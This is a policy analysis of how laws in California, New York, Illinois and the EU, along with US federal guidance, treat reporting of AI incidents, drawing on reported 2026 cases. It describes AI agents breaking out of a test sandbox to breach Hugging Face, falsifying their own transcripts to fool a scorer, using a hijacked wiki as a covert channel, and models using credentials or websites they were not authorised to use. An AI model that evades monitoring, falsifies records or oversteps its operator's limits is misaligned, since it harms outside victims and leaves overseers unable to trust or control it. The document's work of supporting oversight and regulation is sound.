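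Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies while an outside lab was testing its cybersecurity skills. According to Google's account, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model guessed login details that it believed the test allowed it to use. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google made its statement on 18 September. The harm Google describes is the unauthorised access itself.

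Anthropic's twenty visa applications did not involve a break-in, and the State Department processed none of them. The company noticed them in late September, about four months after the first, told the government itself, and disclosed the episode publicly in October.

These companies were slow for different reasons. Anthropic took months to notice what its model had done but only a week or two to disclose it. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the incident but waited to disclose it. A reporting deadline can deal with delays in disclosure but does little about delays in detection.

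### What the state laws count as an incident

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

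The first three all require harm. The second requires enormous harm, because the statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would hear about such an event anyway.

The wording also doesn't cover the theft of model weights by itself. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was killed or injured as a result, and by then the thief might have had the model for a year. A legislature that wants reports to help with security should make the theft itself reportable.

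A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has got into a hospital's network and changed equipment settings, but has not yet hurt a patient. Unless the agent deceived the developer, the event fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule does not apply until the agent injures someone.

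New York and Illinois shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena say all three states define a reportable incident identically, so the two newer laws will produce faster reports of the same few events.

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

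The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The event must meet all three of that category's conditions.

For the incident to be reportable, the agents must have deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they had simply used every means available to finish the task, and nobody had said publicly whether they tried to hide it. In late August, the outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but Snow had given his answer about two weeks before that report.

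Under SB 53, the deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Mission Local describes the law more narrowly, as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would exclude all or nearly all of these four events. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks, and Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the statute's condition.

They consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model increase the damage it could do, and a break-in that does limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. The breach can still reasonably be considered reportable. The statute's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human supervision, and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both. The condition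 concerns what the event shows about future risk, so the small amount of damage this time doesn't matter. But a company deciding for itself whether to report would have a strong incentive to conclude that the condition wasn't met.

The deception category is also badly designed. A company can seldom tell without an investigation whether a model deceived it or what an event implies about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only once the company has established these facts, even though reports are meant to help establish them.

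SB 53's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, although Governor Newsom's office defended the law as "designed to be updated". Cal OES has one indirect way to widen reporting, which is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, so reporting would widen only among developers that chose a stricter one.

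The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has joined those who want the legislature to strengthen SB 53. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

### The EU's "serious incident"

The AI Act's definition also depends on harm, but much less of it. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this.

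A provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from Article 55. The Code of Practice turns this into fixed periods, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Kind of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
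| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code gives a company longer to report a death than a power cut. This order makes sense if quick reports are meant to let officials limit the damage, since a failure in a power network or a stolen model can go on doing harm for days. It makes less sense if whatever caused the death could soon kill someone else. These deadlines apply only to companies that follow the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that other companies may show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

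OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers and policy researchers nevertheless disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably was not reportable, because it caused none of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would support the view that OpenAI had to report.

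A second dispute is about whether the Act applied at all. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, so Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how to treat a model that escaped its sandbox. If the exemption still applied, a company would owe no report because it had meant to contain the model, even though it failed to. It would be more sensible to end the exemption when a model affects an outside system. The exemption may also be weaker in this case because Arnold and Llerena name two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and another, and call only the second unreleased.

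OpenAI did not have to settle any of this before reporting. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure can report without conceding much.

If an agent exposes personal data, there may be a separate duty to report the breach. HSF Kramer explains that European and British data protection law applies the same way whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. But those reports go to data protection authorities, who want to know whose information was exposed. An office trying to understand why the agents escaped would learn little from them.

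### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It says a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" their operator has imposed to define the task or keep people in charge. An incident can meet this definition without causing harm.

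An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. It doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples are an agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders without permission, or moves physical machinery in ways nobody approved.

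The same document defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and a network filter stops it, that would normally be a near miss. The definition is open to dispute, because the attempt itself might count as a significant uninstructed action if it got past another control first.

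Notifying the government is the ninth of the document's ten practices. As Hoefer describes, the guidance sets up channels for companies to tell all three agencies about control incidents and near misses. It also advises companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, and set up a way for affected outsiders to report incidents to them. An organisation in Hugging Face's position would then know whom to call. But companies are not required to follow any of these practices.

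### The four incidents under each definition

No court has applied any of these definitions to the four incidents. The answers below follow from the wording and from what the companies have disclosed.

| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, text alone | EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidance | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception category | Disputed | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies | Yes |
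| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | Not clearly | Doubtful without serious harm | Arguable, as a cybersecurity breach | Yes, if nobody instructed it |
| Gemini and three companies | Not clearly | Doubtful without serious harm | Arguable, as a cybersecurity breach | Very probably |
| Anthropic's model and the visa form | No | No | No, since it breached no system | Probably, if "significant" |

A duty built on the federal definition would therefore have covered at least three of the four incidents. Whether it would also have covered the visa case depends on the word "significant". Anthropic could have argued that twenty incomplete forms that nobody processed were not significant. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like the control incidents the guidance describes. That is the better reading, because the model did on a live government website what its operator had told it to do on a practice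 copy.

In the Gemini case, the model reportedly mistook the login details for part of the test. A state law that applies only to deception would probably not cover such a mistake, but the federal definition depends on the operator's instructions, not the model's beliefs. It is less clear who the operator was, because an outside lab was testing Google's model. Google and the lab might each have expected the other to report. A law should make the developer responsible for reporting and require anyone testing its models to inform it promptly.

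The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directs, so it would not cover a criminal who bypassed a model's safeguards and used it to attack a hospital. It also would not cover a person stealing the model's weights. A reporting law that borrowed the definition would need to add serious misuse and the loss of model weights as separate grounds for a report.

A rule that covers an incident does not ensure early warning of it, either. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each had to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach nearly a month sooner, and officials would have known about Gemini's break-ins well before journalists did. The deadline would have helped less with the visa forms, because Anthropic failed to notice them for months. It would also have done little for Hugging Face, which knew about the attack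 before OpenAI did. An earlier warning to Hugging Face could have come only from whatever OpenAI saw in May.

### How many reports a wide definition would bring

A wide definition could produce too many reports. Johnson writes that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. If companies had to report all of them, the important ones could be hard to find. Banks' cash reports show the risk, since law enforcement opened only about one in twenty of those filed over ten years.

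Suppose developers together had 2,000 control incidents a year and ten near misses for every incident. If an official spent four hours on each report, the incidents would take 8,000 hours and the near misses 80,000, which together is a year's work for about 52 people. Now suppose the office spent 40 hours on each of the 20 most serious incidents and 15 minutes on each of the others, and received the near misses only as totals in a routine report. The incidents would take about 1,300 hours, which is less than one person's working year. The definition is equally wide in both cases, but the workload depends on how much the company must write, and the office must read, about each event.

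Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the burden on companies. Because the state laws require very little in an incident report, legislatures can require reports on many more kinds of event, and save narrow definitions for duties that take more work. They propose choosing events by how much a report would change what the government or public knows about the risks. Companies would then report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. This test describes well what officials need, but it would make a poor legal definition, since a company could always say that it had expected the behaviour. It works better as a guide for a regulator with the power to revise a list of reportable events, including by removing an event once everyone understood it.

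*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that governments also require companies to report near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use. Near misses are useful because serious accidents are rare. Hoefer argues that many near misses together can show which controls fail repeatedly and which behaviours look alarming in tests but seldom lead to harm. An official who reads about one agent's escape can't tell whether it was a freak event, but if five companies report that their agents keep trying to get past the same kind of network filter, the official knows that the filter needs a backup.

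The irregular activity OpenAI saw in May is the best recent argument for this. A short notice at the time would have let an office ask whether the sandbox was secure, about two months before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. But outsiders know too little about what OpenAI saw to say whether anyone should have recognised it as a near miss, and many companies presumably see irregular activity that comes to nothing.

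A duty to report every near miss could also lead companies to look for them less carefully. An agent that a control blocks does no visible damage, so a company with poor monitoring would have few near misses to report and would appear safer than one with good monitoring. If regulators or newspapers ranked companies by their totals, those with the best monitoring would rank worst. Officials would have to read each total alongside a description of how the company finds near misses, and avoid treating a high number as a sign of bad conduct.

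For these reasons, requiring a full report on every near miss would be a mistake, but leaving near misses out would lose warnings that come without harm. A company could report totals by type each quarter and write separate reports only on near misses in which the last remaining safeguard stopped the agent. Engineers can usually establish that from their records, whereas deciding whether a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" takes judgement.

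### When the clock starts

Deadlines look easy to compare until one asks what they run from.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is at imminent risk |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days from awareness that the model was involved |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediately |
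| US cyber rule for critical infrastructure, not yet final | 72 hours for substantial incidents; 24 hours for ransom payments |

The last rule, included for comparison, covers companies that run critical infrastructure. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and the rule has missed its statutory deadline (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). A legislature that leaves definitions and deadlines to a later rule may wait years for the first mandatory report, so it should write a simple reporting duty into the law and let the agency refine it.

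A deadline can run from the event, from its discovery, or from the moment the company confirms what happened. In another Anthropic incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline counted from discovery, but it would have missed any deadline shorter than about two months counted from the event.

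Counting the deadline from when an incident happens would give companies a strong reason to monitor their agents, but it would also punish them for not reporting incidents they did not know about. Some would discover an incident only after the deadline had passed, and might then decide not to report it.

Counting the deadline from discovery is fairer, and California does so, but it lets a company put off its deadline by not looking for incidents. Incidents are also difficult to discover for companies that do look. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because the models produce too much data for people to read. Küsters adds that recognising misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising an alarm across millions of records. A deadline can't solve this, so a reporting law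 needs a separate requirement to monitor agents and keep logs, as the federal guidance already recommends.

Counting the deadline from when an incident is confirmed makes reports more accurate but rewards slow investigations. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited for its internal investigation to finish, and its apology amounts to an admission that it should not have waited. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems address this by counting from when the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

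When the clock starts can matter as much as how long the deadline is. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face breach from the disclosure of 16 July, and it publicly confirmed its own part on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 19 July if counted from the disclosure, or 24 July if counted from the confirmation. California's 15-day deadline, had the breach qualified, would have fallen on 31 July or 5 August. If the rule started the clock at discovery, OpenAI could also have argued for the later date, on the grounds that it discovered Hugging Face's incident on 16 July but discovered its own only when it realised it was involved.

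A good rule would count the deadline from when the company has reason to suspect that its model was involved. It would also require the report to give the dates of the event, the first warning sign, the discovery and the notice. An official could then see if a company had taken two months to detect an event, even if the report arrived on time.

### A short notice first, then a full report

During an incident, a company knows little about what is happening, and the people who could write the report are trying to stop the agent. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest requiring only a simple notice where fast reporting would interfere with the response. The company would submit a thorough report once it has resolved the incident or when officials ask for one. They think only a small number of the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and that many events, including breaches like the one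 at Hugging Face, could have longer deadlines.

They are right about the full report but probably too lenient about the first notice. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions and took only a weekend to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Even a notice sent within 72 hours would come too late to stop an attack like that. But the victim could still learn from it where the attack came from, and officials could warn others whom the same agents may have reached. Both are more useful in the first days than a month later. The notice needs only a few lines to state what system the agent reached, whether the agent is still active, which model was involved, and whom to call.

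California's law allows 15 days, which is too long for an incident report that needs only a date, a short description and a couple of other details. It then lets the company decide whether to file an amended report, so officials may never receive more detail. Under the EU's Code, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

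The deadline should also depend on how serious the incident is. The federal agencies advise companies to score the severity of control incidents but have left a common scale for future work. Harm is a poor basis for such a scale, because nobody knows the full harm on the first day. What the agent reached is easier to establish early. One workable set of tiers would be:

| What happened | First notice | Later report |
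|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger, or an agent is still active in someone else's system | To those affected at once; to the government within 24 hours | Full report within 30 days, with updates until the company resolves the incident |
| An agent entered an outside system, or weights left the company, but the company has since contained the problem | To those affected at once; to the government within 72 hours | Full report within 30 days |
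| An agent broke its operator's limits without entering a protected system | To anyone affected at once; to the government within 15 days | Only if officials ask |
| A near miss | None | Totals in the next routine report, with details where only one safeguard was left |

The Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini incidents would fall in the second tier, or in the first if the company found out while the agents were still inside the systems. The visa applications would fall in the third. A company that is unsure should have to use the higher tier and be allowed to move the incident down later. Reading an unnecessary notice takes an official a few minutes, but failing to send a necessary one could do much more harm to the next organisation the agents reach.

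## Getting full and truthful reports

A company can meet every reporting deadline and still leave out important information. It may do so on purpose, because a full report could lead to lawsuits, put off customers, or show competitors how it trains its models. It may also do so in good faith, because it does not know what its models did. The threat of a penalty may make a secretive company disclose more, but it can't make a company report facts that nobody there knows.

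OpenAI knew very little about the July 2026 breach in the first days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. If an official had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's models had attacked anyone, the company could honestly have said that it knew of no such attack.

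OpenAI later said in an update that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, The Decoder reports. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists further admissions, including that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and had leaked images from 53 ChatGPT users.

Companies' own safety frameworks are a poor substitute for a reporting duty. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but each company chooses what to promise. A company could promise to "consider" informing officials and keep that promise without telling them anything.

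### Penalties for false statements

American federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not misstate how they follow their own frameworks. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

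These rules work against a company that makes a false statement and leaves evidence that it knew the statement was false. They do little to prevent vague answers, and the good-faith exemption may protect a company that never looked for problems. For example, if a company with poor monitoring must report whether any agent reached an outside system during the quarter, it can truthfully answer "none that we know of".

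A better form would require the company to state which records it searched, for which dates, by what method, and what share of its agents' activity those records cover. An auditor can check each answer, and a company that gets one wrong will find it harder to claim it acted in good faith. A named executive should sign the form, as chief executives of listed American companies do for their accounts. The executive then has a personal reason to question the engineers before signing.

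### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Outside investigators can look for what a company missed or left out. After the breach, OpenAI ran its own review, which its Safety and Security Committee oversaw (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI's 37-page report and the outside investigators' 91-page report both came out on 26 August.

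METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke to nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add.

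| Term | What the investigators had | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Examine the message boards agents had used since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files, all supplied by OpenAI | Search OpenAI's systems directly |
| The main model | Records of what it had done | Run it to see what else it would do |
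| Questions | Which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the effect of the test | Judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, or establish how training produced the behaviour |
| Publication | A free hand to describe the scope and terms | Publish other non-public information that OpenAI wanted to remove |

Even within these limits, the investigators corrected the earlier belief that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They also corrected the common explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test.

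The test asked each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the proof for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified flaw, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a scorer. A developer who thought the agents had wanted the answers would protect the answers better, but after reading METR's account it would also look for impossible tasks in its own tests.

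METR also found that some agents had learned to falsify their transcripts by replacing part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, all of which looked like small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and did not mention fooling people. OpenAI could therefore argue that its agents were not deceiving "the frontier developer" and that California's law does not cover the breach, but this argument is not strong because the scorer was OpenAI's own tool.

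OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's, from before the attack to the days after it. But Forlini notes that it includes neither the prompt OpenAI gave the agents nor any of the agents' actual messages. METR fills part of this gap by explaining that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents were not simply following a careless instruction to win by any means.

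METR could not determine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also doubted its own reading of the evidence. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts that were often millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It once failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. An investigator with more time should repeat the main analyses with another developer's model, which could run on the investigated company's machines if secrecy is a concern.

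### What a compulsory investigation would change

METR says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure, and a company with more to hide than OpenAI may not invite anyone.

In a brief, GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It says that the voluntary investigations of 2026 found concrete lessons but that their narrow scope left important questions open. The EU does not require an external investigation.

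A law would have to specify what OpenAI decided for itself. An official should choose the investigator, the questions and the period covered, which should run from the earliest known warning sign until the company has regained control. The investigator should be able to request more records and run the model under secure conditions. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps and eventually received more than four times as many, which led it to expand and revise its report substantially. An investigator without the right to request more records might have had to publish the less complete version.

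Companies could remove legitimate trade secrets from the public version of a report, while the government receives the full one. METR opened its report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without this being noted in the text. Every investigator should have the right to publish such a statement, because it lets readers know when something is missing without revealing what it is.

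Cost limits how many incidents can be fully investigated. Twenty investigations a year on METR's scale would use about $8 million of model time, which the largest developers could easily pay for through a levy, but two thousand would use $800 million. A legislature could reserve full investigations for cases where an agent entered an outside system or the company lost control of its model's weights, and let officials add near misses they think are important.

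### Preserving records and tracing agents

An investigator can only examine what the company kept. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Some records also had gaps because the agents' working environments had reset and wiped recent history. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

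The agents could also have altered the evidence. By 19 July they had administrator rights on the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially changed the record, but cannot rule it out.

GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve. The July breach suggests a fairly short list:

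- each agent's reasoning and commands, with the time of every action;
- the instructions the agent received, including any from other agents;
- a copy of these records in a place the agents cannot reach or change;
- the version of the model involved, so that investigators can test it later.

OpenAI kept the main model but deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. These are sensible security measures, and a law could allow them as long as investigators can get supervised access.

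Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If transcripts averaged five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of about four bytes each, 1,300 of them would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A developer runs far more agents than that, but it could delete most records after a fixed period and keep only those connected to an incident. Theft is the greater danger, since the records contain details of unreleased models and sometimes of other people's systems.

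Records are of little use to a victim who doesn't know whose agent attacked. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had identified its attacker as an autonomous AI agent and gone to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. GovAI's fourth recommendation is more reliable attribution of agents, which means connecting an action to the agent that took it and the company running that agent. For example, a developer might have its agents attach to their network traffic an identifier that only the developer and the government could trace.

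That would help with agents that leave their permitted bounds by mistake, but less with agents like those in July, which got onto the internet partly through a hacked computing environment rented by another company's customer. A victim who traced the traffic might have found only that customer. An agent trying to hide would also remove the identifier if it could, so developers would have to add it at a point in the network that their agents do not control.

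### Employees, victims and outside testers

Investigations and records are useful only once somebody knows about an incident. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

Employees are the best source when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run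 an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers and notices strange traffic may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and an outside contractor who tests models is not an employee of the developer. The weak definition of an incident also limits the protection. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, so an employee who told the attorney general about it could not have argued that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to report it, and would have had to show a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who works for or with a developer and reasonably believes that a control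 incident has happened, whether or not the company had to report it.

Even a well-protected employee can't report an incident that nobody at the company has noticed. Victims can, because they see what happened on their own systems. Hugging Face, for example, publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. But some victims don't notice an incident, and those who do seldom know its cause. Officials will also never learn from victims about an incident that has no obvious victim, such as a model deceiving its developer during training.

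The receiving office can partly make up for this by combining reports. When a victim reports an attack by an unknown agent, the office could ask every frontier developer to search its records for contact with the victim's systems and to answer in writing within a day or two. In July, such a request might have led OpenAI to its own agents slightly sooner than its monitoring tool did. If an attack sets off no alert at the developer, the request might be the only way anyone finds out whose agent was responsible.

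Outside testers catch weaknesses before they cause an incident, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5. They need permission to test and somewhere to send the results. A developer could otherwise keep flaws out of its reports by banning customers from looking for them or by making its testers sign away the right to talk to officials. A reporting law should make such terms unenforceable for reports to the receiving office.

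### Audits

An audit checks whether a company does what it says it does. An auditor can compare a quarterly summary with the test results behind it, count how many agent records the company reviews, or plant a fake incident to see whether the monitoring finds it. Audits are good at catching neglect because they happen whether or not anything has gone wrong, but they are more likely to miss a single event between visits, especially one absent from the company's records.

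Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. At the federal level, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to oversee the safety of its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by the end of January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

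Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor has looked at anything. None of the dated commitments requires a company to show the government what the auditor finds. The companies must also write their own standards, and an auditor can only check a company against standards that exist.

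In both arrangements the company hires its auditor, who may want to be hired again. METR's remarks about its drafting suggest that even an unpaid investigator feels some of this pressure. Lawmakers could have the receiving office assign auditors from an approved list, charge the company for the work, and change the auditor every few years. They could also require the auditor to send its report to the office and the company at the same time.

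Even an honest company and a careful auditor cannot fully correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can report the test results accurately and still be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

### Safe harbours

All these tools make silence riskier, but governments can also reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly. A safe harbour gives full or partial legal protection to a company that reports promptly and truthfully. GovAI recommends that governments pilot such arrangements to encourage early, candid reports.

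At a White House meeting on 12 November 2026, officials from the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an administration official who asked not to be named because the meeting was private. The Super Intelligence Force officials argued that agencies' existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

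This was a sharp turn from a month earlier, when the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and resolve security incidents.

Accounts of the meeting differ on whom the relief is for. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) describes an effort to get critical infrastructure providers to detail attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also describes critical sectors as the target, and adds that the US law behind cyber information sharing was due to expire in December. The difference matters because a power company that reports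 an attack by somebody else's agent is mostly a victim, so protecting it does little harm. An AI developer whose own agent broke into the power company had the best chance of preventing the attack, and protecting the developer could make it less careful.

The case for protecting developers anyway is that officials cannot fix problems they never hear about. Other companies may have concluded that saying nothing is safer after seeing how the White House reacted when Anthropic reported its own visa applications. But a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to spend money on prevention, which economists call moral hazard. Victims may also lose compensation if the protection covers their claims.

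An invented example shows how these effects interact. A company discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. If it reports the incident, it will pay 30 units, with 15 going to the government as a penalty and 15 to the victims as compensation. If it hides the incident and is found out, it will lose 100 units, including the 15 in compensation. The chance of being found out is 20%, so hiding the incident costs 20 units on average.

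| Invented case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Company's cheaper choice | What victims can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 30 | 20 | Hide | 3 |
| Government waives its penalty for those who report | 15 | 20 | Report | 15 |
| Law also removes victims' claims | 0 | 20 | Report | 0 |
| No relief, but a 40% chance of discovery | 30 | 40 | Report | 15 |

Waiving the penalty makes reporting the cheaper choice, and the victims do five times better than before because they learn that they have a claim. But the incident now costs the company 15 units instead of 20, so it will spend a little less on preventing the next one. Removing the victims' claims as well is much worse, because the company already had enough reason to report and now has no financial reason to prevent incidents.

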